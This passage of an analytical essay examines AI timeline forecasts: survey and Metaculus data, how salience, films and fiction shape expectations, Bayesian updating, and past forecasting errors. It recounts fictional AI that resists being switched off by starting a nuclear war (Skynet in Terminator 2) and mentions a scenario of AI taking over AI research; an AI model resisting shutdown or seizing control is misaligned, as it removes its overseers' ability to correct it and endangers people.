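| December 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 3 months | August 2032 | 8 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2 years 1 month | October 2032 | 6 years 3 months |

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. It moved later even between August 2025 and July 2026, when the products people could use improved a great deal. The forecast date for the first general AI system has changed less, although it dipped to 2031 in April 2025.

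A forecast date can keep moving back without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. If they always think the milestone has a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving in any given month, they will always expect to wait about 26 months for an even chance of seeing it. So a constant wait of about two years suggests that better products didn't make forecasters think the milestone was closer, but it doesn't mean they became more pessimistic about AI.

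The forecasts also depend on the exact rules for when a milestone counts as reached. The full question about the first general AI system is when it will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a system that could pass the required tests would not count if its laboratory never ran them. The Sentience Institute adds that Metaculus users' incentives to be accurate are unclear.

### Why the public can seem both faster and slower than experts

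In the AIMS survey, the public expected AGI to arrive decades earlier than most AI researchers did. But the public expected slower progress than experts did on a question about software tasks, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question, which concerned METR's time horizon, was when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

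The two surveys' results probably differ because they asked about very different things. In the AIMS survey, respondents could decide for themselves what AGI meant, and people with a modest idea of AGI would give an early date. The institute's question specified the length of the task, the kind of work and the success rate. Someone could think that AGI is two years away because ChatGPT already seems rather general, yet doubt that a machine will soon do a whole day of skilled work without supervision.

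People also had little reason to think hard about the AIMS question, which was one of more than a hundred in the survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers to the first three surveys. Their forecasts could still be wrong, but they are more likely to reflect careful thought than first impressions.

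Anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number already in mind, may have contributed too. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at the 80 per cent level. People who had that figure in mind may have thought eight hours was a long way off. The AIMS question gave respondents no current level of AI to start from, and "two years" or "five years" is an easy answer for someone who has no idea.

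The institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to do at that success rate by the end of 2026. Those answers make the public's date look odd. The third column below shows when AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks if task length kept doubling at the pace each group expected for the rest of 2026.

| Group | Expected by the end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Date the group gave |
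|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Autumn 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | Autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | End of 2027 | 2037 |

In the short term, the public expected nearly as much progress as the experts did, but its two answers are consistent only if progress then slows enormously. Failing to allow for compound growth can't fully explain the public's date, because even if AI gained a constant 1.5 hours every eight months, it would reach eight hours in 2029. These are group medians, so it's possible that no one gave both answers, and some people may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But I suspect, though no known survey settles it, that many people pictured an ordinary working day and felt that handing it to a machine was a long way off.

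### More attention or better evidence?

After ChatGPT appeared, the public and AI researchers both expected advanced AI sooner. One explanation is salience, or how readily something draws attention or comes to mind. AI was suddenly in the news, at work and on people's phones, and it may have seemed nearer just because people thought about it more. The other explanation is that people learned what computers could do. Many had assumed that computers couldn't hold a conversation or write a decent essay, and when they found out otherwise, it was reasonable to expect advanced AI sooner.

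Surveys taken before and after a launch can't show whether attention or evidence changed people's forecasts, because a successful product brings both. The researchers already knew about language models, so ChatGPT's existence should have surprised them less, yet their dates moved by decades. This suggests they were responding to how good the new systems were. But attention may also have influenced them, since they were reading the same headlines as everyone else and much of the attention was on their own field.

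The Metaculus forecasts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users between the summers of 2025 and 2026, so AI became more salient, but the forecast date for weakly general AI moved further away. Salience evidently wasn't the main influence on those forecasts. However, Metaculus users are unusual because they choose to spend their free time studying the exact wording of questions.

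An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing people bad news about AI. News that AI has failed at something draws attention to AI, but it is also evidence that AI is less capable than people thought. It should make advanced AI seem nearer if salience matters more, and further away if evidence does.

Researchers could recruit a representative sample and define a milestone precisely, such as an AI that can do any job a person can do from home. They would then divide people at random into four groups:

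| What the group receives | Expected dates if salience matters | Expected dates if evidence matters |
|---|---|---|
| A text about something unrelated | No change | No change |
| Reminders of AI that they already know well | Earlier | No change |
| A plain report of a success they hadn't heard of | Earlier | Earlier |
| A plain report of a failure they hadn't heard of | Earlier | Later |

The reports would have to be true, equally long and equally interesting, so that one wasn't more memorable than the other. A short quiz beforehand would show whether each person already knew the news. The researchers should also ask when people expect something unrelated, such as a crewed landing on Mars, to check whether the reports make them more optimistic about technology in general.

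A second test would be to ask everyone again a month later. An effect of salience should fade once people stop thinking about the reports, while an effect of evidence should last as long as they remember what they learned.

Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 30 per cent of people in the first group expect the milestone within ten years. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent in another group, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of the four groups, or 5,600 altogether. With groups of about 500, Jones and Skiena could reliably detect only larger changes.

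The second group's results would need careful interpretation, because a reminder might lead someone to reconsider what they already know, such as how much of their own job a chatbot now does. If they then give an earlier date, salience has caused the change, but by making them use evidence they had ignored. To find out how often this happens, the researchers could ask people to explain their new dates and check whether they mention specific things AI can do.

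A separate trial could test whether everyday use of a chatbot makes AGI seem nearer, which a simple comparison of users and non-users can't do. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users free access to a good chatbot for three months, then compare when the two halves expect AGI to arrive. The trial wouldn't explain any difference, because three months of use would give people both frequent reminders of AI and plenty of evidence of what it can do.

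## What do films and novels do to expectations?

Many people knew AI from films before they had knowingly used any. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Forty per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, and 13 per cent from using products that contain it. When asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, about a quarter gave "futuristic" answers, a category that included robots, aliens and Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

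ChatGPT came out three years later, and since then many more people have probably learned about AI by using it. But films may still affect what they picture when someone asks how near advanced AI is.

### Robots that already work

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) covers 134 science-fiction films and series with at least one robot. The paper describes these as some of the best, but a film needed only a viewer rating above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. The researchers mostly chose films that were popular at the time, and about a third came from the previous five years. They counted a robot that appears in several films only once, which left 108 robots.

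Of these, 74 had roughly human bodies, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level. Films rarely deal with the engineering problems behind such machines. One exception is *Next Gen*, a 2018 animation in which a robot runs short of storage and has to erase some of its memories. Films usually show a robot that already works, and little of the weaker versions that Christiano expects companies to sell first.

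Fictional robots are also more obedient than their reputation suggests. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) quote a Hungarian student who thought that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control of us. Yet Saffari and colleagues found that 49 of the 59 fictional robots working as servants or assistants were loyal to their owners. The student could still be partly right, because a plot about robots taking control needs only one rebellious robot, and the 59 don't include soldiers such as the Terminator. People may also remember the rebels more easily, as the availability heuristic would predict.

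Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked for recurring themes in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer | Losing one's identity |
| A life without work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils people's desires | People no longer needing one another |
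| Power over others | AI turning against us |

Each hope for AI turns into a fear when people lose control of it. An AI servant that does all the work is welcome as long as somebody can still tell it what to do. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI.

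All eight themes concern what powerful AI would do to people's lives rather than how long it would take to build, so someone could know these stories well without having learned anything about timelines.

### One machine and one moment

The Royal Society offers several reasons why fictional AI so often has a body. People in the West tend to think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form. They also imagine machines doing jobs that people do now. Film and television also need something to show, and viewers can easily identify with the robots in the series *Westworld* because human actors play them.

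Similar needs probably affect how AI arrives in a story. A gradual arrival might involve thousands of engineers, ten years of slightly better software and no obvious villain. A screenwriter can much more easily build a two-hour film around a single machine that wakes up at a particular moment and becomes an enemy the hero can fight.

The plot also needs something to go wrong. Isaac Asimov invented laws meant to stop the robots in his stories from harming people. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls them a storytelling device and points out, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Fictional safeguards therefore fail far more often than they would if writers cared only about accuracy, and their failures are not evidence of how well real ones work.

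In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer system called Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by starting a nuclear war, which is how the public finds out what has happened. In Garfinkel's terms, this is a sudden emergence with an explosive aftermath, and it all happens within 25 days.

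In *Her* (2013), AI is something people buy. Theodore, a lonely man who already has a simple voice assistant that reads his email, installs a new operating system. It names itself Samantha, sorts out his old messages and eventually becomes his girlfriend. Other people have one too, and nobody seems to see this as a historic change. But Samantha keeps improving. She later tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them, and soon all the operating systems leave.

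Even *Her* has a kind of rapid takeoff, though the city looks much the same the next morning. Viewers who think of *Terminator 2* may wait for a single unmistakable event and conclude that nothing important has happened because it hasn't come, while those who think of *Her* may see each new chatbot as another step towards Samantha. Neither film is an argument for gradual or sudden arrival, though there are serious arguments for both.

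### Why a good plot is a poor forecast

Yudkowsky objected to this use of films in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some then reasoned from these stories as if they were historical cases, even though events a writer made up are not evidence of what can really happen.

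Someone can make this mistake without believing the film is true. If a conversation about AI starts with robot soldiers, people tend to discuss whether real ones would be stronger or weaker, or arrive earlier or later. They may never ask why they are discussing robot soldiers instead of the thousands of other possibilities that deserve as much attention.

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom described a related problem that he called good-story bias. People may misjudge how likely a future is because of how good a story it makes. He gave the example of human extinction without any warning. Few people would pay to watch a film about it, but it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots.

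A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and AI spreads gradually through ordinary products in 900 of them and arrives in a jump in the other 100. If writers can get a good film out of half of the jumps but only one in a hundred of the gradual futures, they will make 50 films about a jump and 9 about gradual change. Someone who treated those films as a fair sample would put the chance of a jump at 85 per cent, when it is 10 per cent.

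If 500 of the futures contained a jump instead, the share of films about jumps would rise to 98 per cent. Audiences would see nearly the same mixture of films whether the true chance of a jump was 10 or 50 per cent, so they could learn very little about that chance from the films. Real writers don't start from a list of possible futures, so their films are even less informative.

Detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a plot needs six things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 12 per cent (0.7⁶). A film's story about a named computer, a date, a military base and a nuclear war is easier to believe than the bare claim that AI might escape human control, but it can't be more probable, because it is only one of the ways AI could escape.

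Correcting for good-story bias means giving films no weight in the forecast. Films often show AI arriving suddenly, but that is no reason to consider a sudden arrival less likely than the other evidence suggests.

### When fiction makes AI seem near or far

Advanced AI may seem closer when a product resembles an AI character from fiction. When OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film featuring an AI named Samantha. Someone who hears a chatbot laugh at a joke and thinks of Samantha may assume that the chatbot also has her memory, moods and wishes.

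Science fiction may influence researchers too. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that exaggerated claims about AGI are easy to believe because people readily see human qualities in machines, companies have a lot of money at stake, and the media often portray AI with science-fiction imagery. They criticise the excitement over a 2023 finding that language models contain something like a map of the world. When they fed blurred geographical coordinates into a small untrained network, they could still recover rough locations from its internal activity, so such a pattern is poor evidence of intelligence by itself. However, they didn't test whether science fiction makes people more likely to misread such patterns.

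Fiction can also make advanced AI seem far away, if people compare a product with a robot and notice what it lacks. Before ChatGPT's release, Vicsek and Pinter interviewed students, several of whom had used only basic assistants such as Siri and didn't consider them genuine AI. A voice assistant has no body, waits for instructions and has no plans of its own. In an earlier British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, a quarter of people associated AI mainly with robots, according to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024).

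That comparison could mislead people today. A program that does a week of coding in a data centre looks nothing like the 74 humanoid robots in the film study, but it is probably a better sign of a research feedback loop than a machine that can walk across a room. People waiting for a convincing robot could miss most of the progress that matters to forecasters.

### The "just science fiction" objection

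A forecast may seem absurd because it sounds like the plot of a film or novel. In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, to warn newspaper readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection at more length in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They say that a technology's appearance in fiction is not evidence for or against it, because science-fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" whose every idea must turn out false.

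Their main example is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described bombs that ran on nuclear energy, though he thought they would burn intensely for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent President Roosevelt a letter urging the United States to try to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Roosevelt took the letter seriously and set up a committee on uranium. If he had first met the idea in Wells's novel, he might have dismissed the letter as science fiction.

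One successful prediction doesn't show that novelists are good forecasters, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it does. Wells had learned about radioactivity from the work of the chemist Frederick Soddy, and his novel was only as reliable as that science. Anyone in 1914 who wanted to know whether such a bomb was possible would have done better to read Soddy than Wells.

A more sensible version of the objection is that dramatic predictions usually fail. If Anyone Builds It accepts that "nothing ever happens" is a good rule most of the time, but adds that its failures include some of the most important moments in history. This is true, though it doesn't help anyone recognise such a moment in advance. It is reasonable to start with a low probability for any claim that the world is about to change completely, but not to lower it further because the claim resembles a film.

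Writers have imagined so many kinds of AI that almost any forecast resembles one of their stories. A gradual arrival through consumer products sounds like *Her*, and a sudden one sounds like *The Terminator*, so resemblance to fiction is no reason to doubt one forecast more than the other.

The same rule applies to people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, because *Terminator* is no better a reason to worry about AI than to laugh at the worry.

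### What films do to fear and policy views

Researchers have mostly studied how science fiction affects people's feelings about AI or their views on what governments should do about it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films affect opinions on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to frighten people.

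The political scientists Young and Carpenter published the experiment in 2018 and summarise it on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this question before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, so the first group had just been thinking about the films. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them.

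Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on people in general. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and this tendency was stronger if they had answered the film questions first.

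With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly nine percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, so it could have missed a smaller effect of the reminder. The result for heavy viewers is also hard to interpret, because Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign people to spend years watching science fiction, and people who already worry about technology may enjoy films about it going wrong. The stronger reaction after a reminder is better evidence that the films themselves matter to these viewers, because the people who answered the film questions first were chosen at random, although it comes from a small part of the sample.

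Surveys have the same difficulty with cause and effect. Two from 2022, by Brewer and colleagues and by Nader and colleagues, found that science-fiction viewing predicts attitudes towards AI. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing who watches which film. In one such experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. This is an effect of fiction on what people think a robot is, not on when they expect one.

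Fearing an outcome may be separate from expecting it. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to each rate a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The perceived risks and benefits of an outcome almost completely explained how positively people rated it, while its perceived likelihood had no significant relation to that rating. People could therefore strongly dislike an outcome without thinking it any more or less likely. The study wasn't about films, but it suggests that a frightening film could change how people feel about AI without changing their forecasts.

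### Easy to imagine, but a century away

The most useful evidence on expected dates comes from Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was taking a scientific or technical degree. Half of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they actually expected.

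Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them also brought it up. One student hadn't seen *Terminator* but still felt influenced by it, presumably because they knew the plot from jokes and conversations.

The students found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones. Some just named a film, as in "Like the Matrix!", and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare, smarter homes and robots to wash the dishes.

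Most of the students in Budapest did not expect the disasters, even though they could easily imagine them, so a future that is easy to imagine does not always seem likely. They typically thought that science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. They considered the helpful household robots much more achievable. Carroll's students had become more confident of a Carter victory after imagining one, but that was an ordinary possibility in 1976. The Budapest students knew that their images came from films, and seem to have discounted them for that reason.

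The interviews can't establish how common this is. The sample was small and young, and the interviewers asked about futures 50 to 100 years away, which may have encouraged distant dates. The students also gave dates for robot uprisings and the collapse of civilisation, not for AGI, and someone could expect AGI in 2035 but a robot war in 2150 or never.

Even so, the interviews suggest that survey answers could depend on whether a question sounds like a film. In the Swedish survey, two thirds of people said AI would never produce superintelligent machines that humans couldn't control. Some may have had good reasons, but others may have rejected the idea because it sounded like a film plot. Researchers could test this by describing the same system to another group in less dramatic language, for example as software that outperforms any expert and that its owners can't reliably correct.

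Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because these resemble science fiction. A few of the students they interviewed had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. This fits the suggestion, but a few interviews can't show how often people dismiss concerns for this reason or whether it affects public policy.

A film clip would be worth adding to the experiment on reminders and news described earlier, because it brings AI to mind vividly but contains no evidence about real systems. If people who had just watched Skynet become self-aware gave earlier dates for AGI than people who had watched something unrelated, salience would be the likely cause. If they gave later dates, the clip may have made AGI seem like something that only happens in films.

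By the second set of interviews, the students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. After using AI, some found the old stories more plausible because chatbots were fluent, while others thought the stories looked exaggerated next to real AI.

Students' opinions on AI and art changed more clearly. In 2021 and 2022, they often assumed that AI wouldn't produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over creative work.

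## How much should today's AI change a forecast?

The Budapest students had good reason to stop assuming that AI couldn't produce real art, because they had seen it starting to happen. Someone who feels that AGI is near because AI keeps doing things they thought it couldn't do is also responding to evidence, which is mostly not true of someone who feels it because they open the same chatbot every morning.

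An observation is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that it is more likely if AGI is near than if AGI is far away.

### How to weigh a new result

Someone who gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving within ten years can picture 100 possible worlds, with AGI arriving in that time in 25 of them and later or never in the other 75. Suppose an AI then does something impressive that would have happened by now in 60 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second. That leaves 15 worlds in each group, so the forecast should rise to 50 per cent.

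Only the ratio matters. The answer would be the same if the chances were 6 and 2 per cent, because the result would still be three times as likely if AGI is near. The general rule uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if AGI is near ÷ chance of it if AGI is far)

A 25 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 3, or 50 per cent. The effect also depends on where someone starts:

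| If AGI is near, the observation is | 5% becomes | 25% becomes | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third as likely | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Equally likely | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 7% | 33% | 69% |
| 3 times as likely | 14% | 50% | 82% |
| 10 times as likely | 34% | 77% | 94% |

A company will advertise its chatbot whether AGI is five years away or fifty, so a new advertisement should not change the 25 per cent. Nor should another report of the same impressive result, from which you learn only that people are still talking about it. Someone who tripled the odds every time they saw the result would go from 25 per cent to 50, 75, 90 and 96 per cent after four sightings, even though they learned nothing about AI after the first.

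Results from the same system also provide overlapping evidence. GPT-6 Astra did very well on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath in September 2026, and anyone who knew one score should have found the other less surprising. If the second score is then only 1.2 times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, it raises a forecast from 50 to about 55 per cent. It would have to be three times as likely to raise the forecast to 75 per cent.

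Anyone who raises a forecast after each success also has to lower it when a success they half expected doesn't come. If the impressive result in the example had not appeared, the person would have been left with 10 near worlds and 60 far ones, and should have lowered their forecast to 14 per cent. Making this correction is hard in practice because companies hold launches for new abilities but seldom announce failures. Someone who follows AI mainly through launches will therefore tend to feel that AGI is getting closer even in a disappointing year.

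### Why people read the same result differently

The arithmetic is easy, but you have to estimate the ratio by asking how the system got its result. Yudkowsky did this for Deep Blue and AlphaGo. He thought Deep Blue's win mostly taught people something about chess and could easily have happened with AGI a century away, so the ratio was close to 1. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, used more general learning methods, and he took it as a sign that existing techniques would go further than he had expected.

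Experts often disagree about such judgements. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute because people still differed significantly over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. For example, two colleagues might both start with a 25 per cent estimate that AGI is near. If one thinks a new result is three times as likely if AGI is near than if it is not, and the other thinks it is 1.2 times as likely, their estimates will rise to 50 and 29 per cent. More results of the same kind will push their estimates further apart before bringing them closer together.

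### Yudkowsky's "no fire alarm"

Yudkowsky thinks that people who would rather wait for an indisputable result will never get one. His 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

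Yudkowsky thinks each person stayed calm to avoid looking foolish and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. He argues that there will be many signs that AGI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself.

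The people building a technology may not see it coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first sustained one. Yudkowsky picked these two striking cases because they support him, so they don't show how often builders get dates wrong, but they do show that "I can't see how to do it" can feel the same two years before success as fifty years before.

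He also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a word such as "it" refers to in a sentence. AI was then getting 50 to 60 per cent of these right, and the panellist was confident that it wouldn't reach 80 or 90. Within months, a new paper reported about 70 per cent, still below that limit. Yudkowsky thought the silence mattered more, because the panellists had spoken confidently about decades but had trouble naming something AI couldn't do in two years.

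### Grace's reply, and how both read in 2026

Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too relaxed about danger, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily once someone in an official-looking vest told them to go. Her evidence that people ignore alarms is thin, mostly two videos and a month of Twitter posts, but it is enough to show that an alarm doesn't reliably get a group to act.

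Her more important claim is that people usually respond to danger without any single decisive sign. A few worry early, accept some ridicule and look for evidence, and others gradually join them. Scientists who worried about damage to the ozone layer persuaded others this way, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led to national bans on the chemicals responsible. Biologists held a conference on the risks of combining DNA from different organisms after a handful of them raised concerns, although some colleagues objected until the end.

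Yudkowsky's narrower prediction has held up well so far. He imagined that, shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots now hold conversations with more than a billion people, and in October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a single model. Either development would have astonished most people in 2017, but people still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI around 2050. Different definitions explain only part of that gap.

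Grace came closer to predicting what people would do. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities and shelved its planned successor without waiting for everyone to agree about AGI. Grace had pointed out that people build fire alarms. People don't look frightened when they write a cautious rule long before an emergency, or when they later obey it. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity works rather like such a rule. It is a limited alarm, though, because it covers hacking rather than AGI, and because OpenAI wrote the rule, decides whether its own model has met it, and can change it.

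Both arguments favour many small changes to a forecast over one large one. Yudkowsky adds a check for people who feel too uncertain to act. They can ask whether they would feel comfortable preparing if they believed AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date, and everyone else believed it too and thought it right to prepare. If so, their hesitation has more to do with other people than with the date.

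### Forecasts that came too early

Some early AI researchers predicted advances far too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would drive an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

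Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced these predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate how bad the record was. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was careless, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

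A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists also suggests that the famous optimists weren't typical by then. Only 27 per cent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. The second group was right, since no machine had reached that level by 2022.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years away, whenever the forecaster made the prediction. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A forecast of twenty years is convenient because it makes the subject seem important now but won't embarrass the forecaster soon. AI forecasters also get almost no feedback, which people need to become good at prediction.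 Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but someone who predicts AGI in twenty years may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

The paper became better known for another finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. That finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column showing who was an expert. The two researchers had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. They agreed with her, and Armstrong produced new figures:

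| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The differences don't show who was right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the original claim in 2025, nine years after the correction.

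Forecasts that differ by a century can't all be accurate, but AI Impacts notes that the collection could still be informative. Forecasts given as probabilities are also hard to score. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Such machines didn't exist in 2022, but events with a 10 per cent chance usually don't happen, so the experts' forecasts may have been reasonable.

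A more recent forecast that ran ahead of events is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. The view behind it has been influential enough that a yearly survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, was designed partly to track whether it is coming true. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been slower than they predicted.

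This is a real miss, but much smaller than Simon's. If events ran at, say, two thirds of the scenario's speed, the 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would become 48, and superintelligence would arrive in April 2029. That delay would do little to support a forecaster who had never believed in anything so fast.

### Forecasts that came too late

Since 2021, forecasters have repeatedly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of them by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent was extremely unlikely. At the end of that month, Google announced a model that solved about 50 per cent. AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters.

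*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), published five months before ChatGPT, reported that the combined survey forecasts for human-level AI had moved later since 2016, and that most fell between 2040 and 2070. If people were right to change their minds afterwards, these forecasts had also been moving in the wrong direction.

The pattern continued in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in February 2026. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published soon afterwards that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About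 ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a different question gave a misleading impression of the full report. That complaint doesn't affect the programming forecast, which anyone can compare with the scores.

The same experts could still be right about AGI. Someone can badly underestimate AI's score on a programming test and still be right that such scores are weak evidence about whether it could run a hospital. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares earlier forecasts of AI milestones with what happened, and the errors go in both directions. AI that could write simple sorting programs was forecast for 2026 and arrived in 2021. A robot that folds laundry as well as the best humans was forecast for 2021 or 2022, and the article still listed it as undone. Two milestones can't establish a rule, but they fit the wider record, in which progress has been fastest where a computer can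 check the answer.

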